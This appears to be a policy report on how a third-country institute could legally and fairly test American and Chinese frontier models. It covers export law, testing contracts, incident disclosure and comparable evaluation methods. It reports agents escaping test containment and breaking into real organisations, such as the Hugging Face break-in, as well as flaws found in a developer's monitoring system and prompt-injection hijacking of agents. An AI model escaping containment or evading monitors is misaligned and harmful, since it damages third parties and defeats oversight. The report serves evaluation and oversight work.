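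The vaguest laws apply to interviews with a developer's staff. China's State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, forbids people to send state secrets abroad without approval. It also provides for "work secrets", less sensitive official matters that could still do harm if they leaked. A private AI company that works for ministries or the police may know secrets of either kind. The Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, extends to documents and data related to "national security and interests" but does not define that phrase.

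If an engineer in Beijing tells a visiting tester how well a model found weaknesses in the software that runs Chinese power stations, a security official could see the conversation as espionage, even though both people might have thought of it as a safety interview. The engineer would face the greatest danger and could not rely on an assurance from the institute. It would be safer to send written questions that the company's lawyers and the relevant authorities have cleared in advance, though the answers would tell the institute less.

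The table sets out the position in early December 2026.

| What the institute wants | American law | Chinese law | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers through an online service | Older advice says this is not an export, but the June letter treated it as one | Outside the draft export controls | Whether Washington will make the same claim again |
| Parameters of an unreleased model | No standing list entry for parameters; a letter can impose a licence | Registration now for listed technology; a licence under the draft | Whether a safety test qualifies for an automatic Chinese licence |
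| Test logs | Usually free to share, unless an answer contains controlled technology | Data-export rules for important or personal data | When a model's answer becomes controlled or important |
| Staff interviews | Explaining controlled technology to a foreigner can be a release | State-secrets, counter-espionage and export-control laws | What relates to China's "national security and interests" |

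### Developers' own limits

Developers also restrict who may use their models. American AI companies officially bar users in China, as MacCarthy notes, and the Chinese authorities have told people there to uninstall Anthropic's models. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (September 2025), Anthropic extended its location-based restrictions to organisations anywhere in the world if companies based in places such as China own more than 50% of them, directly or indirectly.

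An institute with one Chinese board member would pass that test, but one majority-owned by Chinese companies would fail it, even if every tester worked in Singapore. Restrictions based on location can also apply to staff who travel, so a tester who visits Beijing to interview a Chinese developer should not log in to an American model while there.

Some Chinese licences also exclude whole countries. Tencent's 2025 licence for Hunyuan-A13B, an open-weight model, grants no rights in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Testers in London or Seoul could download the model but would need Tencent's permission to use it lawfully. Britain and South Korea are both possible hosts for the institute, so each new model's licence is worth checking for such exclusions. A company can waive its own limits in a testing agreement, but it cannot waive restrictions set by its government.

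### The European power to demand access

The European Union can demand access from any developer that places a general-purpose model on its market, wherever the developer is based. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to check compliance with the law when the developer's documents do not settle the question. The Commission may ask for access through an online interface or other technical means, including source code, and may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

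The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $70 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be $2.1 billion. If their own government allowed the test, few companies would give up the European market or pay that much to avoid a few weeks of testing.

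The main weakness of the European approach is that it depends on permission from the developer's home state. The European Commission cannot waive an American licence requirement. If Washington forbade a developer to give European testers access, the developer would have to break one law or the other, or withdraw the model from Europe. A Chinese developer might need Beijing's approval to send data to the Commission, which looks more like an enforcement body than a testing institute does. The threat of a fine gives a developer a strong reason to ask its government for permission, and gives that government a reason to consider the request, but the government could still refuse.

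The Act also excludes testing and development before a model reaches the market. European officials can therefore use this power to demand access to a model on sale, but not to one that a company is still preparing. Voluntary agreements let the British institute test models earlier, but they can fail with very little notice.

Singapore's market is too small for it to copy the European threat on its own. It could require an independent test before its public hospitals buy a model, and invite neighbouring governments to do the same. A developer might accept the test as a normal condition of winning a contract. The institute's specialists could also offer to work for the Commission as independent experts. They would gain experience of testing under a legal power, though the Commission would presumably control what they could publish.

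### A Singaporean institute tests two models

Suppose an institute in Singapore has American, Chinese and Singaporean staff. It wants to test a closed American model for four weeks before its release, through a special account with the filters off. It also wants to test an unreleased Chinese model with more than two trillion parameters and interview some of the engineers who built it. The institute would need most of the following permissions.

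| Permission | Who decides | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Early access to the American model | The developer | The company limits the model to American organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1 |
| Agreement that testing can start before or during an American review | The White House, informally | Officials ask the developer to wait and give no end date |
| An export licence, if BIS has sent a letter | BIS | The bureau refuses, delays, or sends its letter halfway through the test |
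| Approval for Chinese staff to use the American model | BIS, if a licence applies; otherwise the developer | A licence covers Singapore but not a deemed re-export to China |
| Preliminary approval and a licence for the Chinese model, or registration under the interim rule | China's commerce ministry, with the science ministry on licences | The developer won't negotiate before it has approval, or the cyber version looks like a banned technology |
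| Approval to send logs and company records abroad | The developer and, for important data, the internet regulator | The records contain users' data or describe controlled techniques |
| Clearance for the interviews | The developer and possibly the security authorities | Nobody will confirm in writing that the questions are lawful |
| Approval for American staff to work on the Chinese model | The institute's lawyers, and BIS if they find a problem | The developer has links to Chinese military intelligence, which US citizens may not support even from abroad |

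The June letter covered exports to any destination, so sending the American model to Singapore could have needed a licence even if the recipient was American. If the Chinese developer did not host its model, the institute would also need chips to run it, and the November chip rule might require the supplier to get a licence for those chips.

The permissions would be simpler if Americans and Singaporeans tested the American model, and Chinese and Singaporeans tested the Chinese one. But each home state would then see a report on its own company's model that no specialist from the rival country had checked, which would waste much of the value of a mixed staff. Dividing employees by nationality could also create legal problems in Singapore, where the Workplace Fairness Act, which Parliament passed in 2025, protects workers from discrimination based on nationality.

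It would be better to divide the work by task, so that everyone could help write the questions and review the scores, but only staff with the right permissions handled a restricted model. Reviewers would need logs detailed enough to spot mistakes, so lawyers would first have to remove any controlled technology from them. This is slower than letting everyone work in the same room, and Chinese reviewers might reasonably complain if lawyers removed too much from the American logs.

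The institute should start with the permissions that could take longest or stop the project. For the Chinese model, it should ask China's commerce ministry whether a cyber test is a banned export and whether the developer's own Singapore servers qualify for an automatic licence. For the American model, the host government should seek a written end date for any review and a place for the institute on any list of trusted partners. The institute and the host government can make these requests before the developers finish their models.

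If either request fails, the institute could wait until both models are on sale and test them through their public services. In early December, no published rule in either country barred this, provided the developers accepted customers in Singapore. The comparison would come too late to prevent a dangerous release, and the filters would stay on, but a hospital or bank could use it to choose between the two products.

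## Writing the agreement with each developer

Even if a developer's home state allows it to cooperate, the institute still has to agree terms with the company. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually write a separate contract for each evaluator and seldom publish it. The fullest public example is OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which includes excerpts from its agreements with testers. Press reports in 2026 described some later terms, also from American companies. Any account of the terms a Chinese developer would ask for is therefore partly guesswork.

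### Scope and timing

The institute will want to choose its own tests and have time to investigate unexpected results. The developer will want to launch on schedule and know in advance what outsiders may see. The developer's home government may want to finish its own review first.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators on 16 November 2026, each on different terms. Apollo Research will have a team of six inside the company for four months, while Transluce, a research lab, has six weeks, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR's first assessment covers a single training run, and OpenAI acknowledged that METR had proposed something broader. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that a company under independent investigation shouldn't dictate different terms to each investigator. Boise State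 Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports OpenAI's answer that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

A workable contract would list the model version, the safeguards that testers may switch off, the tools and the number of requests. It would leave the choice of tests to the institute. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue that a finding should apply only to the version, uses and conditions in its record, so the institute could copy the contract's list into its report. If testers ask for something outside the list, the developer could refuse but would have to give a reason. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) recommend this rule for evaluators who work inside a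 company in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*.

The European code's 20 business days would be a reasonable minimum for testing, counting only days when access is working. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the July break-in at Hugging Face. They needed six days over three visits, and got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. A home-state review should postpone the test rather than shorten it. In return, the developer could launch when the testing period ends, whether or not the report is ready.

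### Confidentiality

OpenAI's contract excerpts make almost everything confidential: its unreleased models and their outputs, the tester's own work and the terms of the contract. Under one excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets. Testers may disclose what a law or court requires, but they must try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings.

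The institute could not accept all of this, because secret terms would prevent it from showing a Chinese developer that an American rival had signed the same ones. A developer's home state, by contrast, worries that technical secrets will reach the rival country through the institute's staff or the host's courts.

The institute could publish a standard contract and keep secret only an annex listing the model versions, dates and security arrangements. The contract would list what counts as confidential, such as parameters, source code and training methods. The institute would own its questions and scores. The exception for legally required disclosures would name the host country's law and give the developer time to object in court.

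Reuters reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have also discussed stopping evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. A ban covering the whole institute would prevent the institute from comparing American and Chinese models, but the ban could reasonably cover individuals. A tester who has seen one company's source code could wait a year before working inside a rival, while colleagues who have seen only scores compare the two companies' models.

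### Security and the test questions

Developers want to control the machines that hold their secrets. In a pilot at OpenAI in July and August 2026, METR and Redwood staff worked under escort on company devices that "never left the premises", according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The developer's home state may also attach conditions to an export licence. The institute wants equal protection for its test questions, which it will often have to send to the developer's servers.

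Each side could take responsibility for security on the machines it runs, report any breach within a day, and let the other side inspect its security arrangements. Once the report is published, the institute would delete any closed parameters it held.

The contract should also ban the developer from training on the test questions, including reworded versions. OpenAI says it gives some testers "zero-data retention", meaning it doesn't keep their requests. The institute should ask for this whenever its questions are secret. A developer or its home state may object that someone has to monitor an account without filters. The two sides could agree to keep an encrypted log that opens only with keys from both, and only after suspected misuse or escape.

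A complete ban on using test examples for training would stop the developer from repairing faults. The institute should give the developer a few examples of each serious failure, let it train on them, and then remove those examples from the test.

### Model outputs and the copying dispute

American developers forbid customers to train competing models on their models' answers, a practice known as distillation. It became a dispute between governments on 8 September 2026, when NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The three agencies said the companies had bypassed geographic restrictions through a grey market of intermediaries, and that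 the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and accused the United States of pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry", according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). It also said distillation was common, including among American companies, and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. Because the ministry rejected the claims but also defended the technique, it is hard to tell which facts it disputes.

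The dispute makes both sides warier of a shared tester. Suppose the institute makes 1,000 attempts at a cyber task and the American model writes 100,000 tokens in each. The log would hold 100 million tokens, far fewer than the agencies allege, but it might include raw reasoning that ordinary customers never see. The agencies list extracting such reasoning among the copiers' tactics. An American developer will therefore ask who can read the log, especially if the institute has Chinese staff.

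A Chinese developer, by contrast, fears that the institute could use its access to look for signs that the model had been trained on output from Claude or GPT, and that the US government could use the results to justify sanctions.

Every company's contract could address both fears in the same words. It would prohibit anyone from using one developer's outputs to train another's model, and no developer would see a rival's raw logs. The institute would record which employees open the logs and promise not to use its test access to investigate copying for any government.

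The ban on distillation would also restrict the institute's own methods. To draw out a Chinese model's full ability, testers might fine-tune it on solutions to practice hacking exercises. If an American model had written those solutions, the institute would be distilling an American model into a Chinese one. Staff should write the practice material themselves or generate it with the model under test.

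Heavy testing can also look like an attempt to copy the model. The American agencies tell companies to watch for accounts that run around the clock, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). They suggest varying the answers or moving suspected copiers to a weaker model without telling them. Either would ruin a test, and the institute might never find out. The contract should list the test accounts, exempt them from these countermeasures and require the developer to report any that are applied by accident.

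### Publication and corrections

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive said outside evaluators should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar promise. Yet two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it sought only the removal of confidential information, not approval of whole reports. Anthropic would presumably treat a new institute in a third country as a new evaluator and reserve the right to approve its reports.

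Two agreements with OpenAI show how much the wording affects what evaluators can publish. CNA reports that after the summer pilot, METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report but published only a broad summary, and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. Apollo's November terms are better, because OpenAI may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

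The developer's home government will want the report to leave out details that help attackers, and may also want to protect a national company from embarrassment. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends maximum transparency by default, with enough information for others to judge a test and, where feasible, repeat it. The UK's AISI notes that this advice still allows evaluators to withhold weapons-related and cyber test data.

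The institute could adopt Apollo's terms and add a deadline. The developer would have 15 working days to point out factual errors and mark any secrets on the confidential list. The institute would decide whether to correct the text, and would print the developer's reply where the two still disagreed. An outside expert whom both sides chose in advance would settle disputes over secrets. If the developer missed the deadline, the institute would publish.

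It should also keep a public list of the changes the developer asked for, with any secrets removed, and say why it accepted or rejected each one. OpenAI did something similar, with the roles reversed, when outside reviewers commented on its risk tests for gpt-oss, an open-weight model. It adopted nine of the 17 recommendations from METR (2025) and gave reasons for rejecting the others.

Such a list would not remove the pressure on testers to stay on good terms with a developer. METR and Redwood changed the emphasis and tone of their Hugging Face report after OpenAI's comments. They said that, apart from confidential details, the changes removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they admitted that the risk of deterring companies from inviting evaluators had influenced how they wrote the report.

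### Dangerous findings

Some findings are too urgent or too harmful for this timetable. If a model can take over a common type of hospital network, criminals could learn the method from a full report, but saying nothing for 15 days could leave hospitals exposed.

The institute should tell the developer first, on the same day, because the developer can change the model or its filters. If the attack depends on an unknown flaw in other software, the institute should also tell that software's maker immediately. If a company leaves serious concerns unresolved, Charnock and colleagues suggest going to its board and, if that fails, to a government. The contract has to explicitly allow this, because a confidentiality clause like OpenAI's would otherwise forbid it. A host-country law requiring the institute to report grave dangers would help, since OpenAI's excerpted terms already allow disclosures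 that the law requires.

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes deciding what to share with other governments by asking whether the information might reveal a company's secrets and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or endanger national security. If both answers are no, the British and American institutes should share the information with the International Network by default. If either answer is unclear, they should decide case by case. If either is clearly yes, they should withhold the information from the Network for now, though they might still give it to a trusted ally.

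Her first group includes evaluation standards and definitions of an AI incident. The middle group includes detailed test methods, along with results that the institutes share after a model's release. The most restricted group includes results that they would share before release.

Suppose the hospital finding concerns a Chinese open-weight model released last week. The score reveals no company secret, but the prompts that produced it would help an attacker. Thurnherr's test suggests that the institute could share the score and a general warning with the Network and withhold the prompts. But the United States belongs to the Network and China does not, so the US government would receive an official warning about a Chinese product, while the Chinese government might have to rely on the developer for that information.

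If the finding concerns an unreleased, closed American model with its filters off, it is commercially sensitive and would reveal to a rival state what the model can do, so Thurnherr's test keeps it from the Network. The developer would know about the finding, and the US government probably would too, but the Chinese government would not.

Much of the difference comes from how the companies release their models. An unreleased Chinese model would get the same protection, and a downloadable American one would get the same early warning. However, the Network's membership puts China at a disadvantage in every case. Thurnherr wrote for institutes in countries with frontier developers, and one of her aims was to protect their lead in AI. A neutral institute cannot adopt that aim. It could keep her two questions but send both home states the same notice whenever it informs the Network.

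| Recipient | Released Chinese open-weight model | Unreleased American closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Everything, the same day | Everything, the same day |
| Developer's home government | Severity and conditions of the test, within a day | Severity and conditions of the test, within a day |
| Other home government | The same notice at the same time | After a fix or release; earlier with the developer's consent or if people are in immediate danger |
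| Network members | The same notice at the same time | When the other home government receives it |
| Public | A warning within days, without the prompts | A report after a fix or 90 days, whichever comes first, without the prompts |

The public warning about the Chinese model comes sooner because attackers can already download the model. For the American model, publishing a flaw before it is fixed would mostly alert people who might try to steal the model. Software makers commonly get up to ninety days to fix a flaw before it is made public.

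The US government might object to the Chinese government receiving any information about an American model, even after release. Developers may also remember that a report of weak safeguards led to the June export order. Even if the contract includes a clause that reporting a danger is not a breach, a government could still react to the report.

The incident channel that the two governments announced in September might eventually carry such notices. But direct lines between them have not always worked. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake. The institute should therefore name contacts in both capitals beforehand, and should not have to wait for an answer before warning potential victims.

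### Containment and liability

Several models reached real organisations during tests in 2026. More disclosures about misbehaving models followed the Hugging Face break-in, including the hacking of an Australian government website, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

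OpenAI ran both the model and the test at the time of the Hugging Face attack, so it is the obvious party to hold responsible for the damage. Responsibility is harder to assign when an institute and a developer share the work. The developer will want protection from claims for damage done by a model whose refusals the institute removed. The institute can't risk bankruptcy over one accident. A home state will object to a foreign tester's agent entering its networks, and will want somebody to compensate any citizens who are harmed.

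Suppose an institute in Singapore is testing a Chinese open-weight model when an agent escapes and disables a German hospital's booking system. The hospital never signed the testing contract, so the contract cannot limit its claim. It could probably sue in Germany, and European Union rules generally apply the law of the country where the damage occurred. If the institute were a government body, it might claim state immunity, and courts differ on how far that immunity covers harm a state causes from abroad. Even if the hospital won, it might have to persuade a Singaporean court to enforce the judgment.

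A claim against the Chinese developer would be weaker, because open-weight licences usually disclaim liability and the institute chose both the changes to the model and the barrier that failed. German prosecutors might also investigate the testers for unauthorised access, although a criminal charge would be hard to prove if the access was accidental.

The fairest rule is for the institute to pay the victim first, from insurance or a guarantee by the host government. It would waive immunity for such claims and accept the courts of the victim's country. It could then recover the money from the developer if the barrier that failed was on the developer's servers, or if the developer had hidden an earlier escape. The institute and the developer could cap what they owe each other, but not what the victim receives. The confidentiality clause must also let the institute tell the victim about the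 escape immediately.

Testers also need some protection. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats, which has led to calls for a "safe harbour". Brundage and colleagues support one for auditors who follow established good practice, provided it doesn't leave a gap in liability. The developer could promise in the contract not to sue testers who follow the agreed containment rules, while the hospital would keep its full claim. Those rules should at least require a simulated network with no route to the internet and a person on duty who can stop the run.

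### Ending the agreement

The developer will want to be able to leave if a test threatens its secrets, while the institute needs to be certain enough of its access to finish testing. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, each giving the other special access with relaxed filters. Soon afterwards, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access in a dispute over terms of use, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*, though both companies said the dispute was unrelated to the tests. Government agreements can change too. CAISI said in May 2026 that it had renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect new directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI plan.

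The contract could require 30 days' notice to end a test early, with immediate suspension only for a security breach or a legal order. The institute would keep the right to publish what it had already found, and could also report that a test had ended early and who ended it, even if a government forbade it to give the reason. A clause barring a developer from withdrawing because of bad results would be hard to enforce, since the developer could give another reason.

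### Which terms should match

The rules on publication, corrections, dangerous findings and outputs should be identical for every developer, and if one negotiates a change, the institute should offer it to all. If only some developers can veto a report, readers won't know whether a missing result means that the institute found no problem or that the company blocked publication. Softer terms for one company would also give its competitors a reason to demand the same. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms partly to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.

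Payment terms should also be the same for every developer. OpenAI offers to pay its outside assessors, through fees or free use of its models, and says payment never depends on the results. Some assessors decline the payment. A publicly funded institute should decline fees from every developer and accept free model use only to run the tests.

Other terms cannot be the same for every developer. Each developer's home state may require its own licence conditions and limits on staff. The American centre's agreements also allow it to test models in classified environments, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). A third country could not offer that to both sides. The institute may have no contract with a Chinese developer whose model it has downloaded, but it should still give that company the same 15 days to correct a draft and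 the same early warning of a dangerous finding.

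## Running tests whose results can be compared

Even when every developer has the same contract, a gap between two models' scores may come from the way the institute ran the tests, and a neighbouring government that repeats the tests may get different scores. Members of the International Network have tested models together three times since 2024, and much of what they learned was about how easily scores change.

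### The three joint exercises

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They used three public question sets, on school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in fourteen languages. Their aim was to learn how to run one test in three places, and they knew that at least two of the sets were probably too easy to tell strong models apart. Each team wrote down choices such as the temperature, NIST reports. Temperature controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of each token. One lesson was that minor differences in method can affect the results, according to TechRepublic's *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*.

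The members presented a second exercise in Paris in February 2025 and a third in Vancouver that July (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). The third exercise had two parts.

| Exercise | Who ran it | Models | Tasks | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | The American, British and Singaporean institutes | Llama 3.1 405B | Three public question sets | 14, in one of the sets |
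| February 2025 | Nine members, led by Singapore, Japan and Britain | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Up to 699 prompts per language, on five kinds of harm | 10 |
| July 2025, leaks and fraud | Singapore, with six other members | One closed and one open-weight model, unnamed | 156 per language | 9 |
| July 2025, cyber attack | Britain, the EU and Australia; Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped with the analysis | Two open-weight models, unnamed | 119 hacking challenges | Not studied |

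The United States took part only in the first exercise, although the cyber testers in the third used its centre's version of one set of challenges. No Chinese institute took part in any of the exercises. The models the Network has named came from American and French companies, so there is no public record of members jointly testing a Chinese model, though an unnamed model may have been Chinese.

The second exercise tested whether safeguards hold outside English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human graders found on average 85% of one model's answers acceptable and 74% of the other's. Results in most other languages were slightly worse than in English. The third exercise tested agents that could use tools, such as email or a file reader, and they did much worse. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations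 Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives average pass rates of 46% and 23% for leaks and fraud, but cautions against comparing them directly with results from the earlier exercise, which used different models and tasks.

For the cyber part, three institutes started from the same settings and then changed them one at a time. This design is good for finding out which changes affect a score, but it shows less about how much two institutes' results differ when both follow the same instructions, which a neighbouring government would want to know. The choice of tasks had the largest effect. At one setting, the two models solved 68% and 57% of the challenges in a set called Intercode, but only about 10% and 8% of those in the harder Cybench. Two institutes could therefore report very different "cyber scores" for the same model.

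The Network had apparently not run a fourth exercise by July 2026, when it met in Seoul. The AI Security Institute's account of that meeting mentions plans for guidance on agents but no further joint test.

### How languages and graders change a score

Translation can break a test without anyone noticing. In the third exercise, some translators changed a name in the task but not in the tool the agent had to use, so the tool failed. Differences in law and culture can also make a test invalid. One prompt used T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* to test for copyright violation, but it no longer worked for the Canadian team that graded the Cantonese answers, because the poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016.

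A model can also look safe because it is incompetent. The Canadian team found that agents working in Farsi were harder to hijack with malicious instructions hidden in a file than agents working in English. They suspected that the models couldn't follow the hidden instructions as well in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved. An institute could check for this by pairing each harmful task with a harmless one that needs the same skills. If the model fails both, its good safety score is weak evidence that it is safe. Testers should also note which language the model answers in. When the Japanese team gave the models one set of prompts in Japanese, 62% of the answers were in English.

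The grader matters as much as the language, particularly when the grader is another AI model. Vij and colleagues include a Japanese test in which people and a judge model graded the same 400 answers from each of two models.

| | Acceptable, by the judge model | Acceptable, by people |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 359 of 400 (90%) | 319 of 400 (80%) |
| Model 2 | 389 of 400 (97%) | 370 of 400 (93%) |
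| Gap between the models | 7.5 points | 12.8 points |

The judge never rejected an answer that people accepted, but it passed 40 of the 81 Model 1 answers that people rejected and 19 of the 30 from Model 2. Because it passed more bad answers from Model 1 than from Model 2, it also made the two models look more alike than they were.

In the second exercise, most such errors came from answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help anyway, which the judge often marked as safe. People and the judge disagreed on 19% of the Japanese answers and 11% of the Mandarin ones, but on 5% or less in four of the ten languages. In the third exercise, the judges were more lenient than people in most languages but stricter in Mandarin. An institute that tested an American model in English and a Chinese one in Mandarin could therefore find a difference between the models that came entirely from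 the judge.

Human graders also disagree. An English grader found an answer about how someone might disable copyright enforcement too vague to act on, while a French grader found a similar answer specific enough to be harmful. In the third exercise, some graders forced every case into pass or fail, while others readily marked cases as impossible to assess. This may be why the Canadian and French teams report pass rates of 57% and 60% for the same model in English.

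### What the Network has agreed

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points that the members agreed on and published after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. Testers should decide what a test is for before they design it, and then choose whether to measure a model at its best or in ordinary use. They should check transcripts for faults, state the uncertainty in every result and consider different languages and cultures. Their reports should describe each evaluation separately, give enough detail for others to repeat it and explain the main findings in words non-specialists can follow.

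Five questions stayed open:

- whether every test needs an explanation of how the measured ability could lead to harm
- what testers should put first when money and time are short
- how much they should publish
- how flexible a report template should be
- how to test a whole AI system rather than a model

France's institute has since suggested that testers with few resources should start from the decision their work will inform, ask which results would change it, and run quick tests before expensive ones. In a statement of 13 February, the American centre called the consensus "preliminary" and said it would continue to advocate for US interests in the Network (CAISI, 2026).

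In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published more detailed guidance, *Best Practice* (2026). Its most useful idea for a third country is to treat grading answers separately from generating them. Graders should always apply the same criteria to every model, but the prompts and settings that produce the answers need to be identical only for some purposes.

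The guidance covers only tests that a computer can grade and that someone else has already built. It doesn't cover tests of agents, safeguards or human uplift, although the members think many of the practices also suit agents. The institute's first standard, on cyber attack and loss of control, concerns agents. The institute's staff can use the Network's methods for it, but the members haven't yet agreed on a procedure for testing agents.

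### A procedure for two institutes

Suppose the institute in Singapore and a partner in another country want to test how well models break into a simulated network. They could work in this order:

1. They write down the exact claim that the test could support, such as "with its filters off, the model breaks in on 30% of single attempts". The words "single attempts" are important, because an institute that counts any success in ten attempts would report a much higher number. The two institutes should also draft the report and have colleagues review it before they receive the model, so that nobody can adjust the claim to fit the result.

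2. They freeze the tasks. First, a person solves each one, because a fault can pass for a lack of ability. One Intercode task told models to use a file called "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", and 4 of one model's 10 attempts failed as a result. The institutes then number the version and check that both hold identical files. They keep separate tasks for practice.

3. They give every model the same budget for elicitation. It should cover staff hours, the number of prompts and tool set-ups that testers may try, and the tokens a model may use in each attempt. Seah and colleagues recommend a token limit beyond the point where more tokens stop helping, which testers can find with a trial run on a similar model.

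4. They choose the languages by asking who will use or misuse the model. For the health ministry, these would be the languages of its patient records. For a comparison of American and Chinese models, every model should face both English and Mandarin, with some tasks written first in each so that neither side gets only translations.

5. They calibrate the graders. A computer can confirm a break-in, but someone still has to judge whether an agent took a permission it shouldn't have. Graders from both institutes could mark the same 100 transcripts without knowing which model wrote them, discuss their differences and rewrite the rules until they mostly agree. If they use a judge model, it should come from a different family than the models under test, as in the second exercise, and people should check a random sample of its marks in each language.

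6. They repeat every task. Over ten attempts each, the two models in the cyber exercise succeeded sometimes and failed at other times on 49% and 57% of the Intercode tasks. The uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so five is a reasonable start.

7. They keep full logs of the model's work and of the grading, with the model version, the settings, the version of the test code and the company that served the model. In the cyber exercise, a search of the logs found signs of technical faults in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. The tasks were still solvable by other routes, but the faults may have lowered one score more than the other.

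8. The partner checks a random sample. It regrades some of the first institute's logs, for which it doesn't need the model, and then runs some of the tasks itself. If regrading changes the score, the graders disagree. If only the new runs change it, the cause is more likely to be chance, the settings or the machines.

The partner would need permission to run closed American models, so regrading is the easier way to check their results. For Chinese open-weight models, the partner can both regrade the results and rerun the tests.

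### Equal settings and best effort

The simplest way to compare two models is to give both the same prompt, tools, temperature and token limit. Another institute can repeat such a test easily, and nobody can accuse the testers of working harder on one model. But the same settings can suit one model better than another.

Developers train their models to work with particular tools. Suppose the American model learned to edit a program one line at a time, while the Chinese model learned to rewrite the whole file. If the institute gives both the one-line tool, the Chinese model may waste half its attempts on formatting errors unrelated to hacking. The cyber exercise provides only suggestive evidence that models depend on different tools. Model E's success rate fell sharply when testers removed the tool for typing commands, while Model F's was about the same whichever of the two main tools they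 removed. However, a broader statistical analysis of the exercise found no significant effect from removing single tools.

Two models run at the same temperature may still be sampled differently. Both models in the exercise ran at the same series of temperatures, but Model F could choose only from the 64 most likely tokens at each step, while Model E had no such limit. As the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on Intercode fell by 39%, while Model F's hardly changed. Seah and colleagues think the token limit may explain the difference. Their closing summary and UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* both swap the two models, but the detailed measurements indicate that Model E's score was the one that fell.

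The size of the budget can even change which model comes first. Model F solved more than half of the Intercode tasks within 125,000 tokens and seems to have been ahead at that point, but with 2.5 million tokens, Model E finished about 11 points ahead. Testers also have to decide whether to equalize budgets in tokens or in some other unit, such as money. A criminal cares about money, and if one model costs a fifth as much per token, the same money buys five times as many attempts.

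The alternative is best effort, in which testers look for the prompt, tools and settings that get the best performance from each model. This is the better basis for a claim about danger, since a determined attacker would do the same. But testers can't prove they found the best set-up, and they may get closer to it with some models than with others, because they know one company's models better or because one developer sends an engineer to help while another doesn't reply.

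The institute can limit this bias by putting equal effort into tuning each model, even though the resulting settings differ. Each model would get the same staff hours, the same number of trial set-ups and the same practice tasks. Each developer could suggest one configuration, which the institute would publish. Suppose the American model scores 50% and the Chinese model 38% with common settings, but 54% and 53% after equal tuning. Most of the 12-point gap came from the set-up, so reporting only the first pair of scores would mislead readers.

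The institute should therefore publish both pairs of scores. The scores from the common settings are more useful to a partner that wants to repeat the test, while a regulator worried about attackers should look at the tuned scores. A hospital whose supplier has fixed the prompt and the tools needs neither pair.

### Whether 62% and 55% disagree

Suppose two institutes each run 200 tasks on the same model, and one finds a success rate of 62% and the other 55%. The difference does not necessarily mean that one of them made a mistake.

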